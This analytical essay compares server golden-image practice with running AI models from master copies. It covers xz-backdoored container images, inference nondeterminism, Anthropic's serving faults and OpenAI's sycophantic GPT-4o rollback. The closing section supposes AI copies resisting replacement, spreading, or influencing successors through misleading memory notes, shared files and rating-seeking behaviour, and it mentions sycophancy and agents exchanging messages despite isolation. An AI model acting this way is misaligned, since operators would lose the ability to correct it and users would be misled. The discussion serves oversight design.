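The counts are unreliable. Kapelinski and colleagues used three vulnerability scanners, and their totals count a flaw once for each scanner that reported it. All three scanners agreed on only 2.7% of the distinct flaws, and 66.8% were reported by just one. The best scanner found about two-thirds of the total. The researchers also did not check whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, and some may be in programs that the container never runs.

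Earlier scans also found flaws in most images. According to Kapelinski and colleagues, Shu and colleagues scanned 356,218 images in 2017 and found more than 180 flaws per image. *Dr. Docker*, a 2025 study, found known flaws in 93.7% of the images it checked. The studies used different scanners and samples, so they can't show whether images have become worse, but they give no sign that the problem is going away.

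A flaw matters more when the image containing it is copied. Among the scanned images with traceable descendants, 23,013 had the zlib flaw, and 1,129,391 other images had inherited a faulty layer from them. Fixing a base image does not fix its descendants, so somebody has to rebuild each one.

### How long a fix takes

After a fix is published, the fleet stays exposed while its operators notice the flaw, rebuild the image, test it and roll it out.

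Noticing a flaw can take the longest, because a scanner may miss it. After the xz back door was discovered in March 2024, jsteffan, a contributor to another version of Linux called Fedora, checked the project's container images with a scanner called Grype and found nothing. *CVE-2024-3094 Impact on Container Registry Layers* reports that jsteffan then built an image that contained the back door on purpose, and Grype missed that too. This was probably because the official record of the flaw did not list any Fedora packages. Listing the version of xz in each image by other means turned up 24 labels that pointed to affected images.

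Fixes spread slowly when images are built on one another but rebuilt on separate schedules. Suppose the shop's web image is built on a company base image, which is built on a public Linux image, and the maintainers of each rebuild it once a month on unrelated dates. A fix waits an average of half a month at each of the three stages, or about 45 days, and could wait almost 90. If each new image triggered the next build, as at Slack, and each stage took 26 minutes, the fix would reach the web image in 78 minutes, plus any extra testing.

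*Docker under Siege* (2025), a review of research on container security, reports that about 70% of images built on another image used an outdated version of it, with a median lag of more than five months. The lag was typically less than a month when the images were first built, so most of the delay seems to come from not rebuilding them afterward. These images were public, and a company with automatic builds may do much better.

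A tool that corrects servers in place can avoid most of this waiting. If it checks for new packages every 30 minutes, a fix reaches servers an average of 15 minutes after the Linux supplier publishes it, no matter how many other images each server's image was built on. If the tool always installs the latest version, the operator doesn't have to notice the flaw.

A fifteen-minute patch leaves no time for testing, and an operator who adds a day of tests loses most of the speed advantage. A running program may keep using the old library until someone restarts it. The tool can also miss servers, and any server started from the old image has the flaw until the tool first runs on it. An operator who patches in place and also starts servers from an image therefore has to update both the running servers and the image.

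When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, it may be best to patch servers in place first and replace them afterward. For ordinary flaws, an operator with automatic builds loses perhaps an hour or two by replacing servers instead, and gets a tested result. The case for replacement is much weaker for an operator who rebuilds by hand a few times a year. Engineers could settle the question for a particular fleet by recording how long each fix took to reach the last server.

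### Who is responsible for an old image

Old images on Docker Hub still contained the xz back door more than a year after its discovery. In August 2025, the security company Binarly reported finding it in 12 Debian images from March 2024. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) also lists images that other people had built on top of those, for a total of more than 35. Four of the listed images were the latest version under their names. Binarly had checked only a small part of Docker Hub, so there were probably more.

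Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 images. A member of Debian's cloud team, replying to a mailing list message about the images, said the team did not maintain them and gave the address of the people who did (Debian, 2025). Those maintainers decided to leave the images in place. According to It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub*, Tianon Gravi gave three reasons: an attacker had very few ways to exploit the back door, the images were extremely old, and they came from development versions of Debian that nobody should have used for real services even when they were new.

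Binarly accepted that people should use current images, and that an attack would require the back door's secret key and network access to a container running a remote-login service. Containers often don't run one. But Binarly argued that leaving a known back door in a public registry was still a serious risk. It sells tools that detect such files, so it has an interest in the problem seeming serious. Still, its list of images built on the affected ones weakens Gravi's third reason, because it shows that some people had used the development versions as a base, and users of those images may not have known.

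Fedora's developers made the opposite choice. One pointed out that the project doesn't delete old images with ordinary security flaws, and asked whether there should be a threshold for deletion. Others replied that this was a deliberate attack and that old containers are riskier to leave around than old installation disks. An installation disk usually has updates and an end-of-life date, whereas a line in somebody's Dockerfile can keep fetching an old container image for years with no warning.

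The 24 affected labels were left over from a change to the script that published Fedora's images, and nobody was sure what they were for. The registry had no obvious way to list images without labels, so the developers couldn't easily tell what else was there. The task was then forgotten for a while. After someone deleted the images, jsteffan tried to download one and couldn't, which confirmed the deletion.

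Both projects had capable people and a well-known flaw, but still had trouble establishing who was responsible for old images. A company can avoid some of this trouble by giving every master a named owner and an end date when it is released. The owner then has to rebuild the master, move its users to a newer one or ask for more time. Customers who insist on an old version make this harder, because someone has to keep fixing that version as long as they use it.

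Operators can't retire a master image as soon as they replace it, because they may need it for a rollback. If they release a new image every week and keep the last four, the oldest will be about a month old. Rolling back to it would bring back any flaw fixed since then, so they should check what those flaws are before they start.

### Keeping the file as well as the recipe

An old master's recipe takes up far less space than its image, but the rebuild experiments are strong evidence that keeping only the recipe is not enough. More than a quarter of the Docker recipes no longer worked after two years, and most of those that did work produced different software. The original images had disappeared even faster, with 57% of those that Malka and colleagues looked for already gone.

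An operator who has kept neither the image nor all of its inputs may be unable to find out what a server was running during a break-in. In the xz case, for example, Binarly studied only Debian's images because Debian keeps its old ones on Docker Hub. Binarly could not say how many images from other projects had contained the back door. Debian's decision to keep its old images left dangerous files in public, but it also let outsiders investigate.

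An operator can archive a retired image without letting anyone start new servers from it, by moving it to separate storage, giving investigators read access, and blocking the systems that launch instances from using it. The operator can also keep the image's hash on a public list so that others can check whether they have a copy. Archiving the old image this way would have met most of Binarly's objection and preserved the evidence, but it would have broken any Dockerfile that still referred to the image.

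The recipe is still worth keeping because an image alone is hard to inspect or change. Engineers need the recipe to make a corrected version, and they need the inputs to ensure that nothing else changes. The Nix results suggest keeping the recipe, the inputs and the image. For an AI model, keeping the stored weights matters even more if nobody can repeat the training run exactly, since they would then be the only way to recover that master.

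Storage costs money, and even the Nix community, whose project is built around old inputs, has debated pruning them from its cache. An operator with a limited budget could keep every master that ran in production and delete those that failed their tests. Whatever it keeps, it should occasionally start an archived image on an isolated machine, because an archive that nobody has tried to use may be incomplete.

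## How far AI models are run from master copies today

The equivalent of a server's golden image for an AI model is its weights, serving software and system prompt together. An archive of the weights alone is incomplete, because they are just numbers until a program uses them. The serving software loads the weights onto specialized chips, does the arithmetic needed to answer users' requests, and distributes those requests among many machines. The operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of written instructions placed before each user's conversation.

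An operator can copy a model's weights as exactly as any other file, but can also change the serving software or the system prompt without changing the weights. Two copies with identical weights can therefore behave differently.

The serving software produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

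### A thousand identical prompts

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are right, but by the end there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

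The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the total. For example, if a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

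Thinking Machines rejects a common explanation for why the order of addition changes in ordinary serving, which is that a chip's many processing units add their results to the total as they finish, at unpredictable times. Its researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip and got identical results every time.

They found that the order of addition depends on other users' requests, because serving software processes several requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each processing unit can work out a whole sum by itself. If the batch is small, that would leave some units idle, so the software splits each long sum among several units and then combines their subtotals. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can get different answers at quiet and busy times.

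The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This was hardest for attention, the step in which the model uses earlier text. There, the researchers fixed the size of each piece of work instead of the number of pieces, so 1,000 items always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Repeatable answers take longer to produce. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the standard software. The researchers had not tried hard to make the repeatable software faster.

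Besides batches, the number or version of the chips can change a model's answers significantly, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper. The effect was especially large in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. A small rounding difference early on can change the reasoning that follows and affect how often the model is right.

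These differences don't change the weights, so a copy that wrote "New York City" is still identical to the others afterward, and so is any copy made from it. But they do make copies harder to check. With ordinary serving software, differences are normal, so an operator can learn almost nothing from a mismatch between two answers. If serving were repeatable, the operator could replay a logged request on a fresh copy of the master, with the same random choices, and investigate any difference in the answer. That would extend Traugott and Brown's rule about treating a difference as a breach, although Thinking Machines does not propose it.

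### Three faults at Anthropic

Faults in the serving software can cause much larger differences between copies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude worse for some users in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and each kind needs its own adjustments. The company aims for answers of the same quality on all of them, which is a looser standard than identical output.

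The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software mistakenly sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The software tends to keep a user on the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

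On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its servers that use Google chips. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

A workaround had hidden the third fault for months. Engineers added it in December 2024, after noticing that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, they traced that problem to parts of the calculation that kept different numbers of digits and so ranked different tokens as most probable. They corrected this and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer necessary. Removing it exposed the third fault, which was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on what the chip had calculated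 just before and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method that was slightly slower.

Anthropic attributes the problem to its infrastructure alone, so the weights on the good and bad servers presumably matched, and comparing them with the master would have shown no difference. The workaround resembles a forgotten setting on an old server that something turns out to depend on. But it was in shared code, so keeping every copy identical would not have removed it.

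Anthropic's usual tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made users' complaints look random. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they struggled to find examples to study. Anthropic said it would start testing quality continuously on the servers that customers use.

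### Withdrawing an update to GPT-4o

Making the copies more alike doesn't help if the master is bad. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was possible only because OpenAI still had that version. Engineers may handle an urgent security flaw in a server fleet in the same order, patching the running servers first and replacing them afterward.

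The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI initially thought that together they may have weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. Engineers take a similar risk when they test software packages separately and install them together.

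One of those changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI makes each update by further central training, so no running copy became the new master. But users' ratings of the running copies' answers helped shape that master, and OpenAI says such ratings can favor agreeable answers. This suggests that a rule against copying changed instances does not stop selection, because a trait that users like can still spread to every copy through the master if operators train on what users reward.

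OpenAI's first notice about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. Burgess likewise complained that one image rarely suits everyone. OpenAI planned to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, which lets one set of weights serve people who want different things but also makes each copy's behavior depend more on things outside the weights.

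### Apple's strict version

Apple applies much tighter rules to the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. When it introduced the system in 2024, in *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to publish the software image of every version it puts into service within 90 days. Apple also records measurements of all the code in a public log from which no one can remove an entry undetected. Before a phone sends a request, it checks for proof that the server is running software recorded in this log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

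Phones send no requests to a server that fails Apple's check, so enforcement doesn't depend only on the operator's staff. With ordinary servers, the operator has to find and remove a machine with the wrong image.

Apple's servers have no remote login or general debugging tools, and nobody can load extra software onto them while they run. Apple makes no exception for outages. It argues that even with carefully designed emergency access, it is extremely hard to limit what administrators do while using it. For example, an administrator who copies data from a failing server to save it may also copy users' private data. Apple's policy is stricter than Google's, which allows emergency access and records it.

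The server deletes the user's data after returning an answer. It also encrypts its data storage with a random key that it never saves and replaces at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable after a restart. Christensen's computers get a similar clean start by restoring an empty snapshot.

Critics question how much outsiders can verify. *Private Cloud Compute* promises to publish the finished programs for every version but only part of the source code. flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that without a reproducible build, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what runs. Outsiders can still compare the published programs with the log, but they have to trust the hardware that reports what a server is running. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an alternative design, calls Apple's guarantees questionable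 because Apple both runs the service and makes the chips that the proof depends on.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that some requests would run in Google's data centers on machines with NVIDIA, Intel and Google chips. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, the proof now relies on at least two independent manufacturers. That partly answers the objection in *OpenPcc*, though Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. flyingpenguin sees the move to Google's data centers as a step backward because Apple's own security chip is not involved. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

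A master version can still contain flaws even when its copies are strictly controlled. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, describes one in Apple's server software that could have let an attacker with a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. Apple fixed it in a new release.

Even Apple sends settings to servers after they start. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded an expansion of Apple's security guide in July 2026. The guide topics it lists include settings that can change while a server is running and an agent for longer conversations with "bounded cross-request state", meaning that the agent carries limited information from one request to the next. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple offers outsiders rewards for finding flaws, including configuration faults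 that accidentally expose users' data.

Apple's rules could also make some faults harder to find. Anthropic's engineers struggled because they could see few of the affected conversations. Apple's staff cannot see any, and its servers can release only the kinds of logs and measurements that Apple has specified in advance. If a fault made answers slightly worse without causing an error, Apple might need longer to notice and explain it.

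### What carries over between conversations

Data deleted from the server can remain elsewhere in the system. An iPhone still holds its owner's data and can send some of it with each request. Other services save notes from a user's conversations and add them to the prompt in later conversations. The notes belong to the user's account, so they outlast any running copy of the model.

OpenAI found that user memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, which is a small piece of evidence that such notes can change behavior. It had no evidence of a broad increase, and it gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

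The effects of a faulty model could outlast a rollback through the notes it saves. Suppose a sycophantic copy tells a user that her business plan is brilliant and saves that judgment in a note. A week later, a copy with the older, better weights reads the note and starts from that judgment. The operator has restored the model but kept some of what the faulty version produced. The shop with forty web servers had the same problem with its customers' addresses.

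Memory can also make a temporary difference last. A rounding error that leads an agent to a wrong conclusion normally affects only that answer, but if the agent saves the conclusion, every later step may rely on it.

An operator could also use the paired test for files that outlive a server to test memory, by giving a user's saved notes to only one of two otherwise identical copies and asking both the same questions. Under ordinary serving, answers can vary between runs, so the operator would have to repeat each question many times to separate the effect of the notes from chance. With Thinking Machines' repeatable software and a temperature of zero, any difference in the answers would come from the notes.

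Copies can also pass information to one another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files. If an agent acts on a file from another agent, a check of its weights would not detect that influence.

### Copying the master and rebuilding it

Model weights most resemble disk images in how operators copy and check them. Apple protects its model files with the same integrity checks it uses for system files. Anthropic, OpenAI and Thinking Machines do not compare models with golden images, so the parallels with their cases are inferences.

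Rebuilding a lost master is much harder for a model than for a server. Training software repeatedly runs the model on examples and calculates how to adjust each weight. According to Thinking Machines, a widely used method for part of the adjustment calculation adds results in whatever order the processing units finish, so two runs on the same machine can produce different weights. Another version of the method avoids this but needs 40% more arithmetic.

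A calculation that always gives the same result on one machine may give a different result on another type of chip or with another version of the software. To repeat a training run years later, an operator would have to keep suitable machines, the original software, the data and a record of every random choice.

Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI uses in its updates, adds another difficulty. The model writes answers, the training software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model learns from its own text. If one prompt can produce 80 different answers, two training runs may soon be learning from different text.

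Thinking Machines found that small numerical differences can even ruin a run of this kind. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to write the answers and another to adjust the weights. Both start with the same weights, but they round differently and so give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The researchers measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ *p* · log(*p* / *q*),

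where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two programs give to each possible token. It is zero only if they agree completely.

They trained a small model on math problems in three ways. When they ignored the mismatch, the model's scores collapsed partway through. When they corrected for it mathematically, training went smoothly and the divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. When they made the two programs agree bit for bit, training also went smoothly and the divergence was exactly zero.

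That experiment shows that two programs can agree exactly in a small training run, but not that anyone can repeat a run that uses thousands of chips for months and get the same weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do not claim to have done this in their accounts of the 2025 incidents. Until someone demonstrates it, an operator should archive the master weights and assume that rerunning the training recipe will not reproduce them.

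If an attempt to rebuild a model produced different weights, the difference would be hard to interpret. When two Docker images have different hashes, engineers can list which packages changed. Two sets of weights might differ in billions of numbers, and engineers could not tell from a list of those numbers whether the new model was safe to use in place of the old one.

### Copies that might resist replacement

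The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that a company can return a very large population of copies to an earlier version in about a day when nothing resists. Unlike a server, an AI copy might try to keep running or to spread. The incidents are not evidence about that, because people introduced the faults and neither company reports that a model interfered with the repair.

Apple designed its system to withstand human attackers, who might be highly skilled and have physical access to the servers. Some of the same measures should also hinder an AI that tried to alter the software it runs on, because the servers accept only code that Apple has approved. This is an inference from the design, not a claim Apple makes. The measures would not stop someone who had stolen a set of weights from running them elsewhere. Apple's devices would not send requests to such a copy, but other people could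 still use it.

A copy could influence later copies without changing or stealing any weights. It could save misleading notes in the memory stored for a user or leave files where other agents will read them. If users' ratings help to train the next master, it could also behave in ways that earn high ratings. Operators provide memory, file access and feedback because these make AI systems more useful, and an outright ban would lose that benefit. To control what passes between copies, an operator would have to inspect the notes, files and ratings as well as the weights.
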